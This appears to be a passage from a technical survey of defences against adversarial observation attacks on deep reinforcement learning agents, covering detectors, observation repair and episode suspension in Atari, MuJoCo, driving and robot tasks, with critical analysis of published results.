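If the prediction is correct, the score has an average of −d/2 and a variance of d/2, where d is the number of values in an action. Neither depends on the situation, so the detector can use the same reference value throughout the episode. For example, the average score for a walking robot with four joint forces is −2 whether the robot is climbing or standing still.

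A single low score may be due to chance. Kazari and colleagues therefore add up the deviations with a standard method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

C ← max(0, C + (m − z)/σ − w)

Here m is the expected score, −d/2, and σ is the score's standard deviation, √(d/2). The allowance, w, is a small amount subtracted at each step so that ordinary variation does not build up. The detector raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold. A second sum, with z − m in place of m − z, detects scores that stay too high, as they would if a hijacked agent always took the most predictable action.

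For example, let d = 4, w = 0.5 and the threshold be 10 (an invented figure). Suppose an attack moves each of the four values two standard deviations from its prediction, with no correlation between them. Then z = −8, and C grows by (−2 + 8)/1.41 − 0.5, or about 3.7, per step, so the alarm comes on the third step. If the attack moves each value by only 1.2 standard deviations, C grows by about 0.12 per step and the alarm takes 82 steps.

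The method relies on the predictions being roughly Gaussian. Kazari and colleagues checked this by comparing average scores in normal episodes with the expected values. The two were very close, for example −2.010 against −2 in one task and −4.441 against −4.5 in another. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training chooses the covariance that makes the observed actions most likely, which pushes the average score towards −d/2 even if the actions are not Gaussian. The match does support using −d/2 as the reference value. But if a normal teammate might pass an obstacle on either side, a single Gaussian would peak in the middle, and driving straight into the obstacle would look normal.

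### Results for the multi-agent detector

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on four tasks from PettingZoo, a collection of multi-agent environments. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. In Tag, three predators chase a prey, and in World Comm, four agents chase an opponent that is gathering food. In Pistonball, ten pistons move a ball to the left by rising and falling. An alarm from any one teammate counted as a detection.

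Kazari and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each attack and 500 without one. ACT is a policy trained to minimise the team's reward, RAND picks actions at random, and GRAD makes small changes to the victim's normal actions in the direction that lowers their estimated value. They also trained attackers to avoid this detector.

The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which summarises detection over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the AUC in brackets after the team's average reward.

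| Task | Reward, no attack | ACT | RAND | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −75.6 (0.995) | −42.7 (0.674) |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 68.1 (0.843) | 90.4 (0.653) |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.4 (0.677) | 34.7 (0.884) |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 202.1 (0.997) | 215.1 (0.581) |

The detector identified ACT, the most damaging attack, almost perfectly in all four tasks. At a very low false-alarm rate, it took no more than five steps on average, counting only the episodes in which it detected the attack.

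Kazari and colleagues' figures do not fully support their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. They call the effect of RAND in World Comm negligible, but it reduced the reward by 19%, two thirds as much as ACT did, and the AUC for detecting it was only 0.677. In Multiwalker, GRAD reduced the reward by 30 points with an AUC of 0.674. The team receives a large penalty in that task if the package falls, which is a losing outcome. The reduction could therefore reflect more dropped packages, but the average reward is not enough to tell.

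The experiments give good evidence for monitoring actions instead of observations to find a hijacked teammate. Kazari and colleagues adapted a detector that looks for unusual observations and had each agent apply it to its own observations. Against ACT, its AUC was 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag. The choice of attacks favours action monitoring, however, because they changed the victim's actions directly and affected its teammates' observations only through the effects of those actions. None of the attacks in the table perturbed an observation. The action-based detector should also respond to an observation perturbation that changes the victim's actions, since it does not depend on the cause, but these results do not test that.

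*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Kazari, Shereen and Dán, describes an earlier method that also predicts teammates' actions but requires a fixed list of possible actions. To use it here, Kazari and colleagues divided each part of an action into three ranges and treated every combination as a separate action. For the nine-part actions in World Comm, this takes 19,683 network outputs, compared with 54 for the Gaussian method. The older method was worse at detecting ACT in every task, with an AUC as low as 0.758 in Pistonball, but better at detecting GRAD and RAND in Tag and World Comm. Kazari and colleagues suggest that GRAD's slight changes may move an action into a different range, making them easier for the older method to detect.

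Detection depended heavily on modelling how the parts of an action vary together. When Kazari and colleagues treated the parts as independent, the AUC against RAND fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. The allowance, w, also needed tuning. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 in Multiwalker reduced the AUC against RAND from 0.99 to 0.55, so a team that set w without examples of attacks could get a much worse detector.

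Unlike AD³, the detector identifies which agent is compromised. When two agents were attacked at once and both had to be identified, its AUC was at least 0.983 in the two tasks tested. Kazari and colleagues mention that a team could remove or replace the compromised agent, or adjust the other agents' policies. They did not test any response, so the results do not show whether the package would stay up after an alarm.

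### Monitoring the network behind the action

AD³ needs hundreds of steps in Pong, which a car in danger of a crash may not have. In *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues describe a detector that can raise an alarm after a single step. It monitors the values produced by two 256-unit layers of the policy network as the network computes an action, rather than the action itself. The network has to calculate these values anyway, so the only extra computation is the detector's own comparison.

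The agent drives on a simulated motorway for up to 40 steps. It receives the positions and velocities of nearby vehicles and chooses whether to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Pintor and colleagues perturbed these observations to force particular actions. The "brake" attack made the agent slow down until it stopped in its lane, the "speed" attack made it accelerate constantly, and the "lane-changing" attack made it alternate between moving left and right.

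To build a profile of normal driving, they recorded the network's activity at one random step from each of 500 clean episodes, then trained eleven standard outlier detectors on these records. Each detector scores how far a new record lies from the normal ones, but they measure this distance differently. For example, a nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the most similar normal records, and a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal region.

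The test used 1,000 clean steps and 1,000 steps from each of three attacks. None of the eleven detectors was trained on attacks. At the largest perturbation size, eight of them had an AUC of 1.00 against all three attacks, and the lowest AUC was 0.90. Weaker perturbations may be harder to distinguish from normal driving.

Pintor and colleagues tested a response to detected attacks, which Kazari and colleagues did not. They added a sixth action, "failsafe", which the car takes whenever the outlier score exceeds the threshold. This action ends the simulated episode and represents the car stopping in the emergency lane. They ran 1,000 episodes for each attack and perturbation size and found that the one-class support vector machine prevented the crashes that the attacks would have caused.

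The detector can also interrupt normal drives, because Pintor and colleagues set its threshold to allow false alarms on 10% of clean steps. If false alarms were independent across steps, 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%, of clean 40-step drives would include at least one. Successive steps resemble each other, so the true share is probably lower, but it could still be high enough to make the car useless. They plot the crash rate for normal driving without the detector but not with it, and they do not report how many normal drives it interrupted.

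The simulation also assumes that stopping is immediate and safe. A real car would have to cross traffic to reach the emergency lane while its observations were still under attack. If it stopped where it was, it would be standing in a driving lane, as it is under the brake attack.

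## Detecting an attack from the observations and repairing them

A car that stops under attack may end up standing in traffic, so it might be safer to restore the true observation and let the car drive on. Repair takes more information than detection because the defence must supply an observation that leads to the right action, not just find enough evidence that something is wrong. Defences get that information from earlier observations, recordings of normal behaviour, or both.

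### Visual Foresight

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used the fact that video-game frames follow predictably from one another. (Yen-Chen Lin, the lead author, also led the work on strategically timed attacks.) Their defence has four steps, which it repeats for every frame:

1. A neural network, the predictor, takes the previous m frames and the agent's last m actions and computes what the current frame should look like.
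2. The policy runs on both the observed frame, x, and the predicted frame, x̂. Each run gives a probability for every action.
3. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities to get a distance, D.
4. If D exceeds a threshold, H, the detector raises an alarm and the agent acts on the predicted frame. Otherwise, it acts on the observed frame.

The distance is:

D = Σ |π(a | x̂) − π(a | x)|

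The sum runs over all actions a, and π(a | x) is the probability the policy assigns to action a for frame x. D ranges from 0, when the two sets of probabilities are identical, to 2.

Suppose the predicted frame gives "up", "down" and "stay" probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. A clean observed frame might give 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, so D is 0.10. If a perturbed frame gives 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 instead, D is 1.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would raise an alarm only for the perturbed frame, and the agent would move up as it should.

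Comparing actions is less sensitive to prediction errors than comparing images. A predicted frame is never exact, and its errors could easily be larger than a faint perturbation, but most of them do not affect the choice of action, so they add little to D.

The predictor must also work during an attack, when the earlier frames may be perturbed too. Lin and colleagues argue that these perturbations do little damage to its predictions because the attacker designs them to mislead the policy, a different network. They trained the predictor on a million attack-free frames per game, recorded while the agent chose 30% of its actions at random. The random actions probably helped, because an attack also leads to moves that a trained agent would rarely make.

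### Visual Foresight in five Atari games

Lin and colleagues tested the defence on Pong, Freeway, Seaquest, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man, with three DQN agents for each game. They attacked the agents with FGSM and two slower methods that refine a perturbation over many rounds. They bounded the perturbations at ε = 0.003, which is less than one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

The attack ratio is the probability that the attacker perturbs any given step. Lin and colleagues report that, at a ratio of 0.5, the precision and recall of Visual Foresight compared favourably in all five games with those of three detectors that were built for image classifiers and examine one frame at a time.

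They counted a perturbation as an attack only if it changed the agent's action. This suits a defence against losing outcomes, since the other perturbations are harmless. They reasoned that counting failed attempts could make a detector look unreasonably good. It might instead make Visual Foresight look worse, because failed attempts probably shift the action probabilities less and are harder to detect. The scores measure how well the detector finds harmful perturbations, and it may miss many harmless ones.

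In three of the games, Lin and colleagues also perturbed 200 frames in a row, paused, and repeated the attack. D was clearly higher during the attacks than between them. The predictor's history contained only perturbed frames after the first m frames of each attack, so this result supports their argument that the predictor can tolerate perturbations aimed at the policy. Visual Foresight can raise an alarm at the first perturbed frame, whereas AD³ ignores the first 400 steps of a Pong game.

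To test recovery, they varied the attack ratio, the share of steps the attacker perturbed, from 0 to 1 and averaged the return over five trials per game. Agents that acted on the predicted frame still performed well at high attack ratios, but agents that responded to each alarm with a random action did not, so the benefit came from the predicted frame. Tekgul and Marchal later measured how many games of Pong the defended agents lost under universal perturbations.

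The defence depends on the accuracy of its predictor. Lin and colleagues saved copies of the Pong predictor at six points in its training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations, and found that the more accurate copies detected attacks better. They consider the method suitable for games and controlled settings such as indoor robotics. Accurate prediction is difficult outdoors because appearances vary widely and what happens next is uncertain.

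Inaccurate predictions also make false alarms harmful. The detector raises an alarm only when the predicted frame would lead to different behaviour, so a false alarm changes how the agent acts. If a new enemy appears without warning in Seaquest, for example, the predicted frame will not contain it. The difference may set off an alarm, and the agent will then act as if the enemy were not there.

### Detect-and-denoise

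Many robots observe lists of joint angles and speeds rather than images. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) protected such robots with two autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. One trained only on normal observations tends to reconstruct unusual ones badly. Both of the paper's autoencoders are recurrent, so they carry information forward from earlier observations.

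One autoencoder is the detector. Its training objective has two parts. It rewards accurate reconstruction of normal observations, and it penalises codes whose distribution strays from a reference bell curve. The penalty is a KL divergence, the measure that AD³ uses to compare action patterns. During deployment, the detector compares each number in the observation, o, with its reconstruction, o′, and raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a threshold, C:

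max |oᵢ − oᵢ′| > C

The other autoencoder, the denoiser, has the same objective, except that its input may be perturbed while its target is always the true observation. The policy receives the denoiser's output at steps that trigger an alarm and the original observation otherwise. Xiong and colleagues optionally add a penalty for perturbations that still change the action after denoising. This resembles SA-MDP training, but it adjusts only the denoiser, not the policy.

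They recorded between 10 and 20 million normal observations for each robot and computed perturbed copies of them. No robot had to fall over to provide training data, which would matter for real machines. But the recordings never show what happens after an attack causes a wrong movement, so the denoiser may be less accurate for a robot that is already stumbling.

Xiong and colleagues tested the defence on five walking and running tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They used four attacks:

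- The opposite attack pushes the robot's action as far as possible from the normal one.
- The Q-function attack looks for the action with the lowest estimated value.
- The optimal attack uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that produces perturbations.
- The enchanting attack is the luring attack described earlier.

The attacker struck only when the estimated value of the situation was low, for example when a robot was close to falling. The table shows average returns for agents trained with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions.

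| Task | Numbers per observation | ε | Defended, no attack | Undefended, opposite attack | Defended, opposite attack | Defended, worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3506 | 390 | 2219 | 2219 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.1 | 4712 | 751 | 4005 | 4005 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 8935 | 1770 | 8946 | 8174 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5804 | 603 | 3516 | 2137 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.15 | 5438 | 431 | 4849 | 4042 |

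The defence raised the return under the opposite attack in every task, although the one-legged Hopper still earned only 63% as much as without an attack. Some results were worse for agents trained with PPO. On Ant, the defended PPO agent earned 1042 under the Q-function attack, compared with 5538 without one.

Xiong and colleagues show pictures of robots falling under attack, but they report returns rather than the number of falls. The return of 2219 on Hopper could come from a robot that always hops slowly or from one that often falls partway through. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence. In separate tests with attackers who did, the return fell in some cases and rose in others.

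### Cost without an attack and comparison with adversarial training

Without an attack, the defended agents kept 91–100% of their original return. The detectors classified at least 95% of normal observations correctly, so the least accurate one could raise about 50 false alarms in an episode of 1,000 steps. Each false alarm only replaces one observation with a reconstruction, which is usually close enough for the robot to keep moving. With this many false alarms, a defence that ended the episode at the first one would be useless.

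Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold low so that the detector missed almost no attacks, and then reduced false alarms as far as they could. As with AD³, this tuning required examples of attacks.

ATLA, a form of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains the agent and a learned attacker in turn, so that each adapts to the other. Averaged over the four attacks, the detect-and-denoise defence earned more reward than ATLA in six of ten comparisons. Under the most damaging attack, it did so in five of ten.

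The ten comparisons use the same ATLA score for each task's TD3 and PPO agents, and combining them makes detect-and-denoise look stronger than it was for PPO. With detect-and-denoise, the PPO agents had a higher average return than ATLA in only two of five tasks, Hopper and Walker2d, and a higher worst-case return only in Hopper. Without an attack, the TD3 agents earned considerably more than the PPO agents on three of the tasks, so part of their advantage probably came from better original policies.

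Detect-and-denoise has a clearer advantage over ATLA when no attack is present. Its return was higher in nine of the ten comparisons and slightly lower in the tenth, PPO on Hopper (3201 versus 3220). If attacks are rare, this advantage may matter more than a moderate difference in return under attack.

### An alarm without a repair

*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) introduces a detector that identifies perturbed observations without predicting or reconstructing them. The detector measures how the policy's loss, J, curves around an observation, s. Here, J is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to its preferred action, so J is small when the policy strongly favours that action.

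The detector takes a small step, η, in a direction that should increase the loss. It then compares the actual loss with the loss that a straight line would predict:

L = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s) · η]

If the loss is roughly quadratic near s, L is proportional to its curvature in the direction of η. A negative L means the loss bends below the straight line. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen record the mean and standard deviation of L while the agent plays without an attack. The detector raises an alarm when L is more than a set number of standard deviations from that mean.

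Suppose the loss at an observation is 0.20 and the straight line predicts 0.25 after the step. L is −0.04 if the actual loss is 0.21, and −0.005 if it is 0.245. With a normal mean of −0.04, a standard deviation of 0.01 and a limit of three standard deviations, only the second value would raise an alarm.

The method works because an attacker has to search for a perturbation, and the search ends when no small further change makes the wrong action much more likely. If the loss curved sharply downwards in some direction, the attacker could improve the perturbation by moving that way, so the search should not have ended there. Clean observations do not come from such a search, so they can have strong negative curvature. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove a limit on the negative curvature at a perturbed observation, assuming that the attacker has found a local optimum, which real attacks do not always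 do.

The tests covered seven Atari games and six attacks, with the detector's threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of clean observations. The detector caught at least 99.4% of FGSM perturbations in every game. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, was harder to detect, with rates between 71.3% and 98.8%, including 85.0% in Pong. The detector takes fairly little computation because it needs only one gradient computation and two runs of the policy for each observation.

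A false-alarm rate of 1% is still high for an agent that acts 15 times a second, because it means a false alarm about every seven seconds. A system that suspends the episode would therefore have to wait for several alarms in a short period. If misses were independent, an attacker who perturbed three Pong frames in a row would escape detection only about 0.3% of the time. Misses matter more for a system that repairs observations, because any perturbed frame that the detector misses can still cause a wrong move.

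Despite its title, the work detects perturbed observations but does not repair or replace them, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen report no returns or losing rates for defended agents. They call their detector the first method for detecting adversarial manipulation in deep reinforcement learning, although Visual Foresight came six years earlier. In principle, when the detector flags an observation, the agent could use Visual Foresight's predicted frame instead or apply a denoiser.

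### Purifying images with diffusion models

More recent defences often repair every observation, whether or not there is evidence of an attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this approach, called purification, for image classifiers, in which one network cleans the image and another classifies the result. Diffusion models are a natural choice for the cleaning because they learn to remove noise from images step by step. They can also generate a new image by starting from pure noise.

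Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, applied purification to Atari agents. They point out that adding noise to each pixel almost always produces an image that the game itself could never display. Their defence adds a little more random noise and then runs the diffusion model's denoising steps, which bring the image closer to those the game can display. The result is a small set, M, of purified frames. The agent chooses the action with the best worst case across the set:

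a = argmaxₐ minₘ Q(m, a)

For example, suppose "up" has a value of 0.9 on one purified frame and 0.1 on another, while "down" has values of 0.6 and 0.5. The agent chooses "down" because its worst value, 0.5, is higher than the worst value for "up", 0.1.

Sun and Zheng tested a full diffusion model and a faster version with fewer denoising steps. The table shows average returns over ten episodes at ε = 15/255, or about 0.059. The PGD attack improves a perturbation through repeated gradient steps, MinBest makes the agent's best action less likely, and PA-AD uses reinforcement learning to plan the attack.

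| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ordinary DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong | SA-MDP training | 21 | −20.8 | −21 | −20 |
| Pong | Full diffusion | 19.9 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Pong | Fast diffusion | 20.8 | 18.3 | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| Freeway | Ordinary DQN | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | SA-MDP training | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | Full diffusion | 28.8 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
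| Freeway | Fast diffusion | 31.2 | 30.7 | 29.4 | 28.9 |

This improves greatly on the earlier results, since the perturbation bound is almost 20 times the one Lin and colleagues used. The same diffusion-based agents worked at every bound tested, although Sun and Zheng trained them with perturbations of only 1/255. The SA-MDP agents did well at 1/255 and, in Pong, at 3/255, but failed at 15/255.

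In Pong, the standard deviation of the defended agents' returns was at most 1.9 under attack at the largest bound. A single loss in ten games would have raised it to at least 6, so these agents lost no games. Ten games per attack are still too few to rule out occasional losses.

Purification accounts for most of this success. When Sun and Zheng gave an ordinary DQN agent one purified frame at a time, without the worst-case rule, it averaged 18.8 in Pong under PA-AD, close to the complete defence's 19.3. An agent using the worst-case rule without purification scored −21.

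Purifying every frame avoids missed detections but can lower the agent's score when there is no attack. On Freeway without an attack, the agent with full diffusion scored 28.8, compared with 34 for the ordinary agent. Purifying only when a detector flags an attack, as in detect-and-denoise, could recover some of this difference but would let some perturbed frames through. Sun and Zheng acknowledge that diffusion slows the agent down and that the faster version reduces the slowdown without eliminating it.

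*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) averages the outputs of three simpler filters: random noise, an autoencoder, and a projection that keeps only the main patterns in the data. Averaging reduces the effect of any one filter's mistakes, but it also makes the result less accurate than the best filter's output when the others do poorly.

### What a repair needs

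Repairing an observation requires an accurate estimate of the true one. Xiong and colleagues prove that, if similar observations lead to similar actions, the loss of value under attack is at most a constant times the largest error of the denoiser that makes the repairs. A low average error is therefore not enough, since one bad reconstruction at a critical moment could make a robot fall.

Many repairs also need a reliable history. Purifying single frames works in Pong because pixel noise makes an image look unnatural, but a false position reading may look normal. For tasks with such readings, Sun and Zheng track the set of positions the agent could be in. At each step, they work out where the agent could have moved and discard positions too far from the new reading.

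Suppose a vehicle on a line is somewhere between 2.0 and 2.4 and moves forward by exactly 1, so it is now between 3.0 and 3.4. A perturbed reading gives 3.7, and the attacker can change readings by at most 0.5, so the true position is between 3.2 and 4.2. Only positions from 3.2 to 3.4 fall in both ranges.

This calculation works even when the attacker perturbs every reading, as long as the defender knows the perturbation bound and how the vehicle moves. Exact sets are impractical for complicated tasks, so Sun and Zheng used a recurrent network to estimate them. In a simple navigation task with ε = 0.5, the defended agent's average return was between 114 and 177 under the three attacks and 163 without an attack. The ordinary agent averaged between −53 and 98 under the same attacks.

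Other methods depend more heavily on knowing the true initial state. DMBP, a diffusion-based predictor for robots and other continuous-control tasks, removes several kinds of noise and adversarial perturbation from observations. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) tested it on observations with a shifting offset and found that it performed poorly when added to the agent on its own, because it relies on true initial states. It worked better after a forecasting model had estimated and removed the offset. The number of denoising steps also had to suit the type and size of the noise, which a defender may not know during an attack.

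During a long attack, the predictor has to rely on either perturbed frames or its own earlier predictions, which contain errors. If each prediction misplaced a ball by half a pixel in the same direction, the ball would be 10 pixels out of place after 20 steps. *WMAttack* (2026) notes the same danger for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, where a corrupted observation distorts the model's predictions and the errors compound.

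The predictor usually works from a summary of the observation, which an encoder produces. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) proves that a robust predictor is not sufficient if the encoder is not robust, because a small perturbation can give the predictor the wrong summary. It also proves that a suitable robust encoder always exists, but training may not find it. Lin and colleagues' argument that perturbations barely affect the predictor therefore holds only while attackers target the policy alone.

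Even a good predictor and a long history may not help if the false observation is plausible. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced returns by more than 50%, even against diffusion-based defences, by giving the agent realistic images that changed the content of the scene.

### World models and robot policies

Some newer agents choose actions using a learned world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change. The difference between its prediction and the actual observation, known as surprise, can be used to detect attacks without a separate prediction network like the one in Visual Foresight.

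*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) used surprise to reject faulty sensor inputs. The method has one version for a single faulty sensor and another for several. It made agents more stable with two quite different world models, DreamerV3 and Cosmos. However, the faults were noise and distractions, and an attacker may be able to choose a perturbation that causes little surprise. *ARB4WM* (2026) notes that recent attack studies have made world-model agents fail with adversarial images.

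Some vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions, write out a plan before they act. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a detector that checks whether the action matches the plan. The detector had an AUC of 0.996 on attacks that swapped the objects named in the plan, but only 0.55 to 0.69 on FGSM perturbations of the camera image. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected at most 38% of the perturbed images.

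A likely reason is that the plan and the action come from the same perturbed image, so they can agree and both be wrong. Visual Foresight avoids this problem by comparing the current frame with a prediction made from earlier frames. A consistency check is useful only if the attack does not affect both of the things it compares in the same way.

*RECLAIM* (2026) repairs images for VLA models attacked with adversarial patches. A patch is a conspicuous pattern that covers a small part of the image, unlike the faint perturbations in the Atari experiments. The defence makes small local edits to the camera image and measures how they change the weight the model gives to different parts of the image (its attention). It uses these changes and the robot's known geometry to locate the patch and choose a treatment, which it rechecks as the robot moves. It needs no additional training.

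On LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, the patches reduced the success rate to 0% when there was no defence. *RECLAIM* raised it to 70.0%.

The repair averages 548.9 milliseconds per control step, so the robot makes fewer than two decisions a second. A robot arm can often wait that long before its next movement, but in Pong about 33 new frames would appear in that time.

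## Stopping the episode when an attack is detected: the Pong experiment

A repaired observation can still lead to the wrong action, and an agent that keeps playing with poor repairs can still lose. For tasks that can end in a clear bad result, Tekgul and colleagues therefore propose that the agent suspend the episode when the detector raises an alarm.

Tekgul and colleagues argue that a successful attack has to keep the agent's return low, run in real time and escape detection. Visual Foresight and SA-MDP training counter the first aim by keeping the return up, but an agent can keep much of its return and still lose. A detector counters the third aim. If the defender stops the game on an alarm, a detected attacker can't cause a loss, however badly the agent is playing. They conclude that combining recovery with suspending the game can reduce the number of losses.

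### The set-up

The suspension experiment used only Pong because it has a clear bad outcome. An attack on Freeway reduces the number of crossings, but Freeway has no opponent to lose to.

The experiment compared an undefended DQN agent with three defended ones, which used Visual Foresight, SA-MDP training, or AD³ with suspension. Each agent played ten games for every combination of the five attacks and two ε values (0.01 and 0.02).

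Tekgul and colleagues wrote their own version of Visual Foresight, which predicted every fourth frame from three earlier ones. They set its threshold to 0.01, the value that gave the best detection and recovery. They downloaded the SA-MDP agent from its developers. This agent takes in one frame at a time, so UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack against it.

The table shows the average return, with the losing rate in brackets. Tekgul and colleagues give no returns for AD³. Without an attack, no agent lost a game.

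| ε | Defence | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | −21.0 (100%) | −20.0 (100%) | −21.0 (100%) | −19.8 (100%) | −21.0 (100%) |
| 0.01 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 (0%) | −19.7 (100%) | 0.7 (0%) | 0.4 (20%) | −21.0 (100%) |
| 0.01 | SA-MDP | 21.0 (0%) | 21.0 (0%) | 21.0 (0%) | 21.0 (0%) | 21.0 (0%) |
| 0.01 | AD³ | (0%) | (0%) | (0%) | (0%) | (0%) |
| 0.02 | None | −19.9 (100%) | −21.0 (100%) | −20.8 (100%) | −20.0 (100%) | −21.0 (100%) |
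| 0.02 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 (0%) | −19.7 (100%) | 9.4 (0%) | 5.3 (30%) | −20.5 (100%) |
| 0.02 | SA-MDP | −14.6 (90%) | −20.5 (100%) | −20.6 (100%) | −20.6 (100%) | −21.0 (100%) |
| 0.02 | AD³ | (0%) | (0%) | (0%) | (0%) | (0%) |

### Returns beside losing rates

Under UAP-S at ε = 0.01, Visual Foresight had an average margin of 0.7 points but lost no games. The average return and the losing rate also diverged under UAP-O. When the bound doubled, the return rose from 0.4 to 5.3, but the losing rate rose from 20% to 30%. The increase in the losing rate amounts to one game, so it may be chance.

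Ten finished wins cannot have an average return of 0.7, so the returns and losing rates probably come from different games. The UAP-O result at ε = 0.02 has a similar problem. Three losses in ten games with an average return of 5.3 would require a standard deviation of at least 4.1, but Tekgul and colleagues report 3.9.

If the ten games behind the average of 0.7 under the UAP-S attack all ran to the end, the agent lost at least one of them. Its true losing rate under that attack is then above zero, even though it lost none of the ten games used to measure that rate.

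### Where Visual Foresight failed

Visual Foresight defeated FGSM at both bounds but lost every game against OSFW and OSFW(U). Lin and colleagues had tested it against perturbations computed separately for each attacked frame, whereas OSFW and OSFW(U) add the same perturbation throughout a game.

Two features of the defence may explain the difference. In Tekgul and colleagues' version, the predictor supplies only the newest of the four frames in the stack, so the other three still carry the perturbation. The predictor also works from perturbed frames, and it might copy a fixed pattern into its prediction as part of the background. The predicted frame would then lead to the same wrong action as the observed one, and the detector would find no difference between them. Tekgul and colleagues did not test this explanation and note only that detection depends on the predictor's accuracy and the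 threshold.

A larger perturbation bound ε did not always help the attacker. Under UAP-S, the return with Visual Foresight was 0.7 at ε = 0.01, 9.4 at 0.02 and 7.6 at 0.05. A stronger perturbation may shift the action probabilities further and therefore trigger more alarms. Under UAP-O, however, the return fell to −14.1 at ε = 0.05.

The results on Freeway are similar but less extreme. At ε = 0.01, the agent with Visual Foresight scored between 20.9 and 25.8 under the four attacks other than FGSM, compared with at most 4.0 for the undefended agent. At ε = 0.05, the defended agent scored 1.0 under OSFW and 0 under OSFW(U).

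### Where SA-MDP training failed

The SA-MDP agent was trained with a perturbation bound of 1/255. It won every game at ε = 0.01, about two and a half times that bound, but lost 49 of 50 at ε = 0.02, about five times the bound.

This is a harsh test of SA-MDP, which has no guarantee beyond its training bound. It is still a fair test of the defended agent, because a real attacker has no reason to stay within that bound. The defender cannot solve this by training with a larger bound, because doing so produced poor agents.

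The bound ε at which the protection fails depends on the game. On Freeway, the SA-MDP agent scored 30 without an attack, at least 29.4 under every attack at ε = 0.02, and about 21 at ε = 0.05. A defender who had tested only on Freeway would have expected a gradual decline in Pong rather than the collapse that occurred.

### How the scoring rule produces the zeros

At ε = 0.01, SA-MDP and AD³ have the same losing rate, but for different reasons. The SA-MDP agent's average return of 21 means that it won every game 21–0. The agent with AD³ won no attacked games, because the defender abandoned every one.

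Tekgul and colleagues count a game with AD³ as lost only if the computer reaches 21 points first and no alarm has come before then. (Their text joins the two conditions with "or", but clean games without an alarm would then count as losses, and they report none.) The agent itself has no defence in this condition, and under attack it loses every game that runs to the end. Its losing rate therefore depends only on the detector:

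losing rate = 1 − recall

If AD³ had detected eight attacks in ten, the losing rate would have been 20%, so the losing rates of zero at ε = 0.01 reflect the same perfect recall that Tekgul and colleagues had already reported for Pong. The new finding is that AD³ also detected every attack at ε = 0.02.

An alarm counts as a loss avoided whether the score is 0–1 or 0–20. A false alarm in a clean game also counts as "not lost", so AD³'s losing rate of zero doesn't show that it leaves clean games alone. The evidence for that is its precision of 1.0.

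Whether abandoning a game is better than losing it depends on the contest's rules. Tekgul and colleagues write in their conference slides that the agent could "suspend/forfeit" an episode, as if the two were equivalent, but in many contests they are different. A chess player who resigns loses the game, and so does a tennis player who retires injured. If Pong followed the same rule, the agent with AD³ would have a losing rate of 100% under attack, the same as with no defence.

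Suspending an episode is useful when stopping does less harm than losing. An online game service might void a match if it found evidence of tampering. An agent that is penalized for every point it loses would also benefit from stopping early. In such cases, measuring the benefit would require the score at the time of the alarm as well as the losing rate.

### How much ten games can show

AD³ lost none of its 100 attacked games, ten for each combination of five attacks and two bounds. Zero losses in ten games is compatible with a true losing rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were the same for every combination, pooling the games would lower that limit to about 3%. But a defender cannot rely on the pooled figure, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best.

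The intermediate results are even less precise. Visual Foresight lost two of ten games under UAP-O at ε = 0.01, which is compatible with a true losing rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The difference between losing rates of 0% and 100% is much too large to be chance, so the failures of Visual Foresight and SA-MDP are well established for these agents.

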